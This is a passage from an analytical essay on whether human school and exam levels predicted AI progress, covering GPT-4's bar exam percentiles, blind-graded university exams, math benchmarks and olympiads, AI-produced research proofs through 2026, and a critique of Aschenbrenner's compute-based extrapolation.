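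February is a poor choice of month because most February candidates already failed the exam in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of 710 candidates were retaking it. The median score in the Illinois charts, converted to the uniform exam's scale, was about 264 in February and 282 in July. On the July chart, GPT-4's score falls at about the 68th percentile.

About 23 percent of July candidates nationally are repeaters too. To compare GPT-4 with first-time candidates alone, Martínez estimated how their scores were spread. He assumed a bell curve with a mean of 287.6, twice the average first-timer's multiple-choice score. He calculated the standard deviation σ from the pass mark x and the pass rate in New York, using σ = (x − μ) / z, where μ is the mean and z is the number of standard deviations from the mean at which a bell curve cuts off the share of candidates who fail. On this curve,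 GPT-4 is at the 62nd percentile.

Finally, he removed everyone who scored below 270, which leaves the people who could go on to practice law. GPT-4 then drops to the 45th percentile, or the 48th according to the paper's abstract. As a rough illustration of the drop, suppose 30 of every 100 first-timers fail. GPT-4 outscores 62 of the 100, including all 30 who failed, so it outscores 32 of the 70 who passed, or about 46 percent.

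| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates, Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

In NYSBA's *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, Martínez says that first-time candidates are probably the fairest comparison, but that a percentile meant to compare GPT-4 with actual lawyers should include only those who passed. According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the original researchers rejected his conclusion. His last two rows rest on assumptions about the curve, but the July figure comes from a published chart and is enough to show that the 90th percentile describes GPT-4's standing among an unusually weak group.

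Martínez's estimate that GPT-4's written half ranks at the 15th percentile among people who passed is somewhat too low, however. He removed every written score below 135, half the pass mark, which excluded some people who passed. For example, a candidate with 130 on the written half and 145 on multiple choice passes with 275.

The written score is also uncertain because GPT-4's essays were graded differently from real bar exam essays. *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* explains that official graders train for the job, use a detailed point sheet and practice on the same 30 essays until their marks agree. Lawyers on the research team graded GPT-4's essays by comparing them with "good" answers published by Maryland, knowing that a machine had written the essays. They later sent blinded samples to independent lawyers, who gave marks as high or higher. That is some reassurance, but Maryland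 does not say what marks its good answers received.

GPT-4's multiple-choice score held up when Martínez ran the questions 50 more times. The average was 75.6 percent correct, against 75.7 percent across all the original runs. This counts against the complaint, repeated in *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), that the researchers had presented only GPT-4's best performances. Changing the prompt and settings made a bigger difference. GPT-4 got 70.9 percent with a bare instruction to answer the question, and 79.5 percent with worked examples and the best settings. Among candidates who passed, those scores fall at the 48th and 82nd percentiles.

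GPT-4 almost certainly passed the bar exam, since the graders would have had to overrate its written half by more than 28 points for it to fail. Its improvement over GPT-3.5 is also still large in Martínez's re-evaluation. Martínez puts the older model at about the 2nd percentile of first-time candidates, so the gain is about 60 percentile points, compared with the 80 OpenAI reported.

### A university course marked blind

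Caplan and the bar-exam graders knew whose answers they were marking. *Assessing GPT Performance in a Proof-Based University-Level Course Under Blind Grading* (Ding, Soldà and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by submitting AI answers alongside those of more than 120 students in a third-year algorithms course at ETH Zurich. The students had two weeks for each of two take-home exams, which asked them to design algorithms and prove them correct. The AI answers came from two 2024 OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1-preview. A member of the teaching team generated three answers to each exercise, submitted the best and removed giveaways such as repeated headings, and only one grader became suspicious.

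| | Pass mark | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| First exam | 50 | 46 (ahead of 18% of students) | 62 (ahead of 36%) |
| Second exam | 60 | 56 (ahead of 6%) | 92 (ahead of 58%) |

In the roughly four months between the releases of GPT-4o and o1-preview, OpenAI's best publicly available model went from narrowly failing a demanding university course to passing it. The graders found claims without proper justification in seven of GPT-4o's eight exercises and in three of o1-preview's, which helps explain the difference. They also said that confident but invalid arguments were especially tiring to mark because they had to disprove each one.

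The study is small, and some of its conditions favored the models. A teacher picked the best of three answers for the models, but not for the students. However, the students could use the internet and may have used AI themselves, which would make the human baseline harder to beat.

Ding and colleagues also examined how much of o1-preview's success came from solutions in its training data. The model recognized a well-known logic problem that the lecturer had disguised as a question about circuits. The researchers then tried an exercise that a book had printed incorrectly and without a solution, and they found no solution online. On one part of it, o1-preview produced plausible fragments of argument that did not form an explanation. They present this single exercise only as a hint that familiar material accounts for some of the model's success.

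In an earlier blind trial in a distance-learning computer science program, every undergraduate script by ChatGPT passed and every postgraduate script failed. Educational level did separate the work the model could do from the work it could not. But the result came from one program and one generation of models, and it could not be used to predict how long that boundary would last.

### What the marks predicted

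The 2023 exam table was a good guide to results on similar exams. GPT-4 later passed most of the Polish medical exam papers and a second midterm by Caplan. By 2026, one of its successors had outscored the best admitted students on the University of Tokyo's exam, which GPT-4 had failed. Caplan and Barnett have until January 2029 to hold their test, but a forecaster in 2026 would have little reason to put Caplan's chance of winning even as high as his own estimate of 10 to 15 percent.

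For academic work, the marks are evidence of how well a model handles set questions that have an answer and a marking scheme. The ETH exercises are closer to research than most exams because they require original proofs. The model o1-preview did well on them overall but faltered on the exercise with no published solution. A forecaster would not have predicted this from its 92 on the second exam alone.

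The link to legal work was weaker. Martínez points out that the bar exam tests general law rather than the law of any particular state, and that lawyers' work does not consist of answering multiple-choice questions. Candidates also have little reason to aim above the pass mark, so a high percentile means less than it would on the LSAT, where it can decide which law school a person attends. He considers the written half closer to what lawyers do, and he estimated that GPT-4 scored below the average first-time candidate on that half. A law firm deciding in 2023 whether to use the model would have learned more from the 42nd percentile than from the 90th, but neither figure could show whether GPT-4 would get the law of the firm's own state right.

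## Mathematics from school competitions to research

In March 2023, GPT-4 could pass the bar exam but did no better than guessing on a mathematics contest for tenth-graders. In November 2026, a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Tests for school contestants, undergraduates and researchers fall between these two points, and several people had made numerical forecasts of when machines would pass them. This makes mathematics one of the best subjects for checking whether the order of human schooling helps forecasters.

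### The MATH benchmark

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, collected 12,500 problems from American high-school contests. In one problem, a boy has a red marble, a green one, a blue one and three identical yellow ones, and the solver must find how many different pairs he can choose. The answer is seven, because he can choose two yellows or one of six pairs in different colors. A program checks only the final answer, by comparing it with the official one.

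For a human baseline, the researchers gave 20 of the problems to six university students, who had an hour and did all calculations by hand. A computer science PhD student who did not much like mathematics got 8 right, or 40 percent. Three others got 13, 14 and 15. A student who had taken part in the USA Mathematical Olympiad several times got 18, and so did a three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), who made only minor arithmetic errors. These scores are a poor scale for comparing educational levels, because each comes from a single person, one more right answer adds five percentage points, and the doctoral student scored lowest.

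Language models at the time scored between 3.0 and 6.9 percent. Making them larger hardly helped. The smallest model, with 0.1 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), scored 5.4 percent, and one 15 times as large scored 6.9 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues calculated that if the trend continued, a model would need about 10³⁵ parameters to reach 40 percent. GPT-3, the largest they tested, had fewer than 10¹². They concluded that large gains would probably require new algorithms.

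In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, who helped create the MATH benchmark, commissioned forecasters to predict the best score on it each June from 2022 to 2025. Their forecast for 2022 was 12.7 percent, according to the blog post *AI's bewildering rate of change* (2024). They expected 21 percent in 2023, 31 percent in 2024 and 52 percent in 2025, and Steinhardt was surprised that the forecasts were so high.

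The score for June 2022 turned out to be about 50 percent, achieved by Minerva, a Google language model that writes out its reasoning step by step. Wu (2022), in *Minerva*, gave the figure as 51 percent and noted that this level had been predicted for 2025. In *AI forecasting one year in*, Steinhardt reported that the results on two of four benchmarks fell outside the forecasters' 90 percent ranges, though the forecasters still did better than he had.

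Hendrycks and colleagues had made their calculation conditional on the trend continuing, and they were right that researchers needed a better method. Almost everyone misjudged how soon one would arrive. In 2021, models that wrote out a solution before answering did worse than models that answered at once. A year later, Minerva got its score by writing out steps. The forecasters made new predictions in the summer of 2022. The next MATH result fell within their range, according to *AI forecasting two years in*, but their MMLU forecast missed badly for a second time.

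By July 2024, the best models solved more than 90 percent of MATH, matching an International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gold medalist who had taken the test, but they were nowhere near winning a gold medal. According to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, the best general-purpose models could solve only two of the six problems on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. That contest requires full proofs, which the medalist could also write, while MATH requires only a final answer.

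### Olympiad gold

At the IMO, high-school students have two days to write proofs for six problems, each worth seven points. The top twelfth of contestants receive gold medals, according to *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025).

In November 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers who study the risks of advanced AI, exchanged predictions about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave an 8 percent chance that an AI would win gold by the 2025 contest, and a 4 percent chance that one would solve the hardest problem in any year from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold at 16 percent or more. According to a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, apparently by Christiano, he had raised his estimate for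 gold from under 4 percent after looking at actual problems and medal cutoffs.

A common way to score two such forecasts is to take the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that each person gave to the actual outcome. Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit on Christiano if an AI won gold, and Christiano would gain log₂(0.92 / 0.84), or about 0.13 bits, if none did. Gold therefore counted in Yudkowsky's favor, although the lower bound of his forecast was only 16%.

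In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), scoring 35 points out of 42. The contest's coordinators certified the score of Google's model, Gemini Deep Think, according to *Riemann-Bench* (2026). OpenAI's model wrote its proofs under contest time limits, but former IMO medalists, rather than the coordinators, graded them for the company (Liu, 2026, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*).

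Neither model solved the sixth problem. Google's earlier system AlphaProof had solved the problem that *Riemann-Bench* calls the hardest of the 2024 contest. Under Christiano's rules, however, the hardest problem that year was a different one, on combinatorics, which AlphaProof did not solve. The event he had given a 4 percent chance therefore did not happen, but the one he had given an 8 percent chance did.

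Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that observers learned little about AI progress from the medals. The five solved problems were no harder than problems AI systems could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than any they had solved. Five full solutions were just enough for gold. If one of those five had been harder, the same two models might have taken silver, so the date on which a machine "reached gold" depended partly on which problems were chosen.

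A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is strong evidence of a person's promise in research mathematics. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025* cites an estimate that a gold medalist is 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, as someone with a PhD from a top-ten mathematics program. No such record exists for models, so predicting how well they would do in research required separate evidence.

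AI also reached the undergraduate level in less than another four years. *Riemann-Bench* reports that DeepSeekMath-V2, a Chinese model, reached gold-level performance on the 2025 IMO problems and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, the main contest for North American undergraduates.

### From set problems to open ones

Epoch AI built FrontierMath Tier 4 to test mathematics close to research, using problems whose writers already knew the answers. At its launch in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of its 50 problems. Epoch published a corrected version with 43 problems in June 2026. According to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on that version in September. Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two scores are for different problem sets, but the corrections can hardly explain most of the rise.

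Open problems are a different kind of test because there is no known answer to check a solution against. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of them, from minor to famous, which Thomas Bloom catalogs on a website. In October 2025, Kevin Weil of OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved ones. Bloom replied that "open" on his site means only that he knows of no solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that Bloom had missed, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*.

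Real solutions followed within months, though the first were modest. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs for several Erdős problems, which Liu describes as low-hanging fruit. One turned out to be a question from China's 2012 selection test for its IMO team. In February, Google DeepMind's research system Aletheia solved four open problems on its own in a study of 700. Any of the four might have earned it the label "research-level", but its success rate was below 1 percent.

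The same month, eleven mathematicians released ten lemmas, which are smaller results proved on the way to larger ones. Expert reviewers judged about five of OpenAI's solutions correct, and a majority of assessors accepted six of Aletheia's. The lemmas were a fairer sample of daily research than the Erdős list because they came from the mathematicians' current work.

In April, *Riemann-Bench* still described the distance between contest problems and professional research as "vast". In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved one of Erdős's best-known conjectures, which limits how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among n points in a plane. Erdős conjectured that the maximum number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n, at most n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks toward zero as n grows. The model used algebraic number theory to construct arrangements with more pairs than this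 bound allows. According to Liu, many mathematicians consider the result worthy of a top journal because the method was new.

Liu lists the larger claims that followed. Many rely on Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a proof.

| Date (2026) | Result | Checks and disputes |
|---|---|---|
| May | Disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, by an OpenAI model | Nine mathematicians verified and explained it |
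| July | Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions, found with Claude | A proof checker confirmed it within a day; experts care more about the two-dimensional case, still open |
| August | Solutions to ten open problems, by OpenAI's Astra | Lean certificates for all ten; researchers suggested that key ideas came from their unpublished work |
| August | A complex structure on the six-sphere, found with Claude | A mathematician formalized it in Lean; scrutiny continued in November |
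| September | Breakdown of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids under an outside force, by OpenAI agents | Lean certificate; disputes over credit and over whether the formal statement matches the informal one |
| November | The Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude | The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it |
| November | Breakdown of the Navier–Stokes equations without an outside force, found with AI | No independent check at the time of Liu's notes |

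The proof of the Riemann hypothesis received an unusually thorough check. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it on November 20 as 17 million lines of Lean code. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code, two tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement, and several independent programs checked the proof.

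Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he was presenting a complete argument before he had mastered the mathematics around it, and that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he had steered the work toward a promising approach. The proof is therefore evidence of what Claude can do with an expert mathematician, and it is hard to say how far Claude would have got alone.

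### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unnamed internal model, in 372 groups of related results. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company consulted an independent advisory group of mathematicians about how to publish them. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the advisory group did not endorse the findings.

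OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing proofs and correcting claims.

Outside experts have examined only a small part of the rest. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one of those had a Lean verification, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42 percent of the main results had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of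 the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but expects some unverified proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

Liu reports a harsher result for 11 of the manuscripts. A checking program called OSVerify found mistakes in all of them. Liu works with OSVerify's developers and presents the result to show the program's strengths. Also, a mistake in a proof does not always make the theorem false. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume that an unverified manuscript is sound just because OpenAI has not withdrawn it.

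The release contains 372 groups of results, and the model attempted about 4,000 problems. The ratio, roughly 9 percent, is not a success rate, because a group is not the same as a problem and OpenAI published only what it considered significant. Sutherland has asked the company to publish the problems the model failed to solve. Some mathematicians also suspect that the model posed some of the questions itself, because they are so specific or so contrary to what experts believed. Without a list of problems fixed in advance, nobody can compare this model's success rate with that of the next model or of a mathematician.

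A Lean proof covers only the formal statement in the code. Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his colleagues found that the Lean proof for OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations does not match the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code probably solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

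A more serious mismatch concerns Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. On October 26, OpenAI announced a proof that the theory exists mathematically and described this as part of a famous prize problem. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit of Columbia University objects that the problem's official description explicitly excludes the weak kind of existence OpenAI proved, unless the solver also establishes further properties. If he is right, OpenAI overstated the achievement even if the proof is valid.

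### Human order, different timing

Models passed the broad levels of mathematics in roughly the human order. In 2022, Minerva scored 82 percent on GCSE mathematics (a British exam for 16-year-olds), 65 percent on Poland's national mathematics exam, 51 percent on MATH, and 30 percent on a set of undergraduate problems in science and economics. Models reached olympiad gold three years later and produced important research results after that. A forecaster who used only the human order would have predicted the next broad level correctly each time. The same method would have failed for Moravec's robots and for the subjects of the University of Tokyo exam.

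Models progressed on a very different timescale from students. They took about three years to go from half marks on MATH to Olympiad gold, then ten months to go from gold to a result worthy of a top journal. A teenage gold medalist would normally spend most of those ten months on first-year university courses. A forecast of the second step based on the length of a human education would have been wrong by years.

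AI also departs from the human order of learning within research. Liu divides mathematical research into six stages: discovery of a conjecture, problem solving, verification, understanding, communication and application. Contests and AI systems concentrate on problem solving, and the other stages have not kept pace. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read OpenAI's paper on one of his favorite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have rejected it at once. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the papers he saw were better at citing other people's work. A doctoral student must learn to write a readable proof long before solving a famous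 problem. OpenAI's model seems to have done these in the opposite order, so "research mathematician" describes only part of what it can do.

### Why the forecasts were too low

Forecasters in 2021 had one trend to work from, and it described models that could not make use of their own written reasoning. Once models could do so, the trend was useless. The human labels probably misled people too. Christiano raised his estimate after looking at the problems and cutoffs behind the gold medal, and he would have been further off had he relied on the label, which suggests genius.

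Mathematics also suits the way developers train reasoning models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a program marks the attempts, and training makes the successful kinds of reasoning more likely. MATH is almost ideal for this because each problem has one correct answer, 7,500 of the problems are there for training, and a program can compare answers instantly, so developers don't have to pay an expert to read each attempt. A model can still earn the reward by reaching the right answer through bad reasoning, but a proof checker such as Lean can mark every step.

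Checking also helps after training. Liu describes Rethlas, a system in which one AI agent writes a proof and another, which has not seen the first one's reasoning, looks for errors and gaps, and they repeat this until the second agent finds none. On one algebra problem, GPT-5.5 Pro alone gave a wrong proof, while Rethlas, running on GPT-5.5, found a correct one in 44 minutes. A "level" can therefore depend on the software around a model as well as the model itself, and can rise without any change in the model. These are selected examples from people close to the project, so they do not show how often Rethlas helps.

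Liu gives several reasons why research should be harder for machines than contests. An open problem may have no solution, old techniques often fail on new questions, one wrong lemma can ruin weeks of work, and it is hard to tell whether a partial result is worth anything. AI moved from Olympiad gold to research without the long wait that these difficulties gave good reason to expect in 2025. The difficulties are more consistent with low success rates, such as Aletheia's four problems out of 700, because a developer who can check proofs easily can tolerate many failures.

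Most school subjects have no equivalent of the answer keys and proof checkers used in mathematics. For example, a forecaster who extrapolated from progress in mathematics to the rest of the University of Tokyo exam would have expected far better history essays than GPT-5.2 wrote.

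## Aschenbrenner's extrapolation from preschooler to researcher

The forecasters in mathematics predicted scores on particular tests, while Leopold Aschenbrenner used school levels to predict what AI models in general could do. He had worked at OpenAI and had recently founded an investment firm focused on advanced AI. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argued that OpenAI's models had risen from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student in four years. He thought the causes of this rise could be measured and would produce another rise of the same size by the end of 2027, making a model as capable as a researcher.

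### Counting factors of ten

Aschenbrenner chose each label by asking what would have been impressive in a child of that age. He called GPT-2 (2019) a preschooler because it could string together a few plausible sentences and answer some simple factual questions, but could barely count to five. He compared GPT-3 (2020) to an elementary-school pupil because it told longer and more coherent stories, corrected grammar and did very basic arithmetic. He called GPT-4 (2023) a smart high schooler because it wrote and debugged fairly sophisticated code and beat most high-school students on exams. He said it did so on "whatever tests we can give it", overlooking its poor results in AP English Literature and on the AMC 10.

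To explain the rise, he counted orders of magnitude, or "OOMs", of *effective compute*, which is the computation used to train a model multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. One OOM is a factor of ten, and half an OOM is a factor of about three. Because the factors multiply, their OOMs add. If a developer uses ten times as much computation and also finds a method that gets the same performance from a tenth of the computation, effective compute rises by two OOMs, or a hundredfold.

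For computation, he used estimates by Epoch AI. The last column gives the growth that follows from them.

| Model | Training computation (operations) | Growth since the previous model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 4 × 10²¹ | |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ | 75 times, or 1.9 OOMs |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 8 × 10²⁴ to 4 × 10²⁵ | 27 to 133 times, or 1.4 to 2.1 OOMs |

Gains from algorithms are harder to measure because the leading developers no longer publish their methods. The best data come from image classification, where the computation needed for a given performance fell by about half an OOM a year between 2012 and 2021. Epoch AI estimated a similar rate for language models, but with more uncertainty. For the period from GPT-2 to GPT-4, Aschenbrenner estimated gains of only 1 to 2 OOMs, because GPT-3 was basically a larger GPT-2 and most of the known gains came later.

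Aschenbrenner called his third source of progress "unhobbling", meaning changes that let a model use abilities it already has. After training on human ratings, for example, a small model was as popular with raters as a model more than 100 times its size that lacked this training. Letting a model write out its reasoning helped more on mathematics problems than a tenfold increase in effective compute would. On a set of tasks from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, the base version of GPT-4 succeeded 5 percent of the time. With further training, tools and supporting software, it reached nearly 40 percent. Aschenbrenner admitted that he could not put these gains on a single scale, but he thought they were roughly as large as the gains from computation.

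He expected the biggest remaining gain to come from letting models work for longer. GPT-4 could reason coherently for a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words). He assumed that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, so he equated this with a few minutes of human thought, and millions of tokens with several months. He compared GPT-4 to a clever employee five minutes into a new job, with no knowledge of the company and no time to think. If developers fixed both problems and taught models to use a computer, he expected the result to be something like a remote coworker who could finish weeks-long projects.

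Leaving unhobbling aside, Aschenbrenner estimated that effective compute grew by 4.5 to 6 OOMs from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He expected it to grow by another 3 to 6 OOMs from GPT-4 to the end of 2027, with a best guess of about 5. That guess matches yearly growth of half an OOM from computation and another half an OOM from algorithms over the 4.8 years from GPT-4's release to the end of 2027. The low end of his range, 3 OOMs, is at most two-thirds of the earlier growth, so "another jump of the same size" describes his best guess but not the whole range.

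Aschenbrenner acknowledged that comparisons between AI and human intelligence are "difficult and flawed". He described GPT-4 as uneven, better than smart high schoolers at some tasks and unable to do others. He also wrote at length about the "data wall". Developers had already trained models on much of the usable text on the internet, and repeating the same text stops helping after about 16 passes. He guessed that developers would find a way around this, but he saw a real chance that progress would stall. Unhobbling might also stall, leaving expert chatbots that could not do a coworker's job.

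His two main dated claims use human levels as benchmarks. He predicted that models would "outpace college graduates" by 2025/26, and he found it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 they could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. His test for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was whether a system could do that work fully. He also expected superintelligence by the end of the decade, because automated researchers might fit ten years of algorithmic progress into one. His confidence varies, and elsewhere in the essay he writes that "we are on course" for AGI by 2027. He gave no probability, so we can't score his forecast as we can Christiano's and Yudkowsky's forecasts on the Mathematical Olympiad.

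### School years per factor of ten

If the argument is sound, each factor of ten should raise a model by a fairly steady number of school years. Aschenbrenner did not give the ages needed to check this, but he did remark that AI was progressing at roughly three times the pace of child development. That implies about 12 years of child development in four years, which fits a preschooler aged 4 and a high schooler aged 16. The age for GPT-3, the elementary schooler, is uncertain because American elementary schools take children from about 5 to 11.

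If GPT-3 was at the level of an 8-year-old, it was four school years ahead of GPT-2 and used 1.9 OOMs more compute, a gain of about 2.1 school years per OOM. GPT-4 was another eight school years ahead and used 1.4 to 2.1 OOMs more compute than GPT-3, a gain of 3.8 to 5.6 school years per OOM. The table repeats the calculation with GPT-3 at ages 6 and 10. The last column uses effective compute and assigns all of Aschenbrenner's 1 to 2 OOMs of algorithmic gains to the period after GPT-3.

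| Assumed age of GPT-3 | School years per OOM, GPT-2 to GPT-3 | GPT-3 to GPT-4, computation only | GPT-3 to GPT-4, effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.1 | 4.7–7.0 | 2.4–4.1 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 3.8–5.6 | 1.9–3.3 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.8–4.2 | 1.5–2.5 |

In the middle row, which treats GPT-3 as an eight-year-old, each OOM of effective compute added about the same number of school years in both periods, as Aschenbrenner's straight line requires. With a six-year-old GPT-3, each OOM added at least twice as many school years in the second period as in the first, and with a ten-year-old it added fewer in the second. All three ages fit the label "elementary schooler", so the label is too broad to show whether progress per OOM was speeding up, holding steady or slowing down.

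Whether progress sped up or slowed down also depends on whether it is measured per calendar year or per OOM of computation. GPT-3 came one year after GPT-2, and GPT-4 came three years after GPT-3. If GPT-3 is assigned an age of 8, the models advanced four school years in the first calendar year and then slowed to 2.7 a year. With the same labels and ages, progress per OOM sped up.

Readers also disagreed with his threefold pace. One sympathetic reviewer thought that AI was developing at about the same speed as a child. At that speed, AI at the level of a 16-year-old in March 2023 would be at the level of a college student of almost 21 at the end of 2027, not a researcher. The reviewer still found the forecast for 2028 plausible, reasoning that a smart high schooler may be closer to an assistant researcher than Aschenbrenner supposed. The distance between the two levels is as much a matter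 of judgment as the pace, so a slower pace need not change the forecast.

### Other labels for GPT-3

Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, spoke at Dartmouth College in the same month as the essay. *OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Th'12 Shares Optimism for AI's Future* (Golec, 2024) reports that she expected PhD-level intelligence for specific tasks in the coming years. Digital Trends quotes her as calling GPT-3 "maybe toddler-level" and GPT-4 more like a smart high schooler. Someone asked her when AI would reach PhD level, and she replied "a year and a half, let's say", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CTO says AI could reach PhD level in certain fields*.

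Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used different labels at the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025. He said that GPT-3 felt to him like a high-school student, GPT-4 like a college student and GPT-5 like a PhD-level expert (BBC, *OpenAI claims GPT-5 model boosts ChatGPT to 'PhD level'*). GPT-3 has therefore been compared to a toddler, an elementary-school pupil and a high-school student, and two of these comparisons came from OpenAI's leaders.

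Altman may have been thinking of a later version. Aschenbrenner specified the original GPT-3, not the much better GPT-3.5, which passed most of its AP exams and fits the label "high-school student" quite well. This would explain some of the difference between Aschenbrenner and Altman, but not the one between Aschenbrenner and Murati, who agreed about GPT-4 and made their comparisons within days of each other.

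The next table shows how much the slope from GPT-3 to GPT-4 depends on the labels. The assumed ages are 2 for a toddler, 8 for an elementary-school pupil, 16 for a high-school student and 20 for a college student. The last column extends each line by two more OOMs of computation, the increase that Aschenbrenner thought very likely by the end of 2027.

| | GPT-3 | GPT-4 | School years per OOM of computation | "Age" after two more OOMs |
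|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murati | Toddler | Smart high schooler | 6.6–9.8 | 29–36 |
| Aschenbrenner | Elementary schooler | Smart high schooler | 3.8–5.6 | 24–27 |
| Altman | High-school student | College student | 1.9–2.8 | 24–26 |

Murati's slope is about three and a half times Altman's, for the same two models and the same computation. Altman's line ends close to Aschenbrenner's only because he placed GPT-4 four years higher. Murati's line ends at an age that doesn't correspond to any stage of education. The difference between what a 29-year-old and a 36-year-old can do is much smaller than the difference between a 9-year-old and a 16-year-old, and it depends mainly on their work. None of the three made this calculation, and Murati and Altman were talking casually. Still, anyone extending a line through the labels has to choose one of these slopes, and nothing about the models favors one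 over the others.

### What the compute trend can support

School levels form an ordinal scale, so any numbers that preserve the order describe them equally well. Suppose five levels are numbered from 1 to 5: preschooler, elementary schooler, high schooler, college graduate, and researcher. The jump from GPT-2 (preschooler) to GPT-4 (high schooler) is then two levels, and another jump of two leads to researcher. If the list also includes "middle schooler", the first jump becomes three levels, and another jump of three goes one level beyond researcher. Adding a label changes the forecast even though the models are the same. Using ages instead avoids this problem but assumes that every year of growing up adds the same amount of ability.

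A defender of the essay could reasonably answer that the labels only illustrate the forecast, which rests on the trend in compute. Compute can be measured in a definite unit. It had grown fairly steadily for over a decade, and models had improved consistently as it grew. Aschenbrenner could point out that people who trusted this trend had expected something like GPT-4, while the specialists who forecast progress on the MATH benchmark in 2021 were far too pessimistic. (He also cited Caplan as having lost his bet on economics exams, although that bet is still open.)

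The trend supports part of the forecast, that models in 2027 will be much better than GPT-4 on almost any test where GPT-4 was weak. By 2026 this had already happened in mathematics. But the trend does not show that a hundred-thousandfold increase in effective compute would produce a model able to do a researcher's work. OpenAI had not published a forecast even of GPT-4's exam scores, and nobody had a curve relating compute to research ability. Aschenbrenner relied instead on the educational labels, arguing that because the last jump had taken models from preschooler to high schooler, an equal jump would take them to the level of PhDs and experts.

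Aschenbrenner's discussion of longer working time supports the same conclusion better, because it starts from what a researcher does. He places work on a scale from minutes to months, and time has fixed units, unlike school levels. The argument is weaker when it converts tokens into useful work. Aschenbrenner acknowledged that the models of 2024 went off course or got stuck after a while, so a million tokens from GPT-4 would not have equaled months of research.

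Critics of the essay also pointed out that the labels change meaning along the way. The essay called GPT-2 a preschooler because of its most impressive outputs, including a sample about the Civil War that was the best of ten attempts. GPT-2 could not do most of what a preschooler does, above all learn new things every day from a few examples. By the end of the sequence, "researcher" means a system that can do the entire job. A model could produce something at every stage that would be impressive from a person of that age and still be unable to do all of a researcher's work.

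Aschenbrenner's idea of "unhobbling" makes the labels difficult to test. He wrote that GPT-4's "raw intelligence" was mostly there and that most of its limitations came from how people had set it up. If GPT-4 solves a high-school problem, that supports the label "high schooler", and if it fails, the failure can be attributed to hobbling. METR's results give the idea some support, since they show large gains from the same base model. But hobbling can only be used to defend the label against a failure if someone says beforehand which failures better tools and training should remove.

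### How far apart the human levels are

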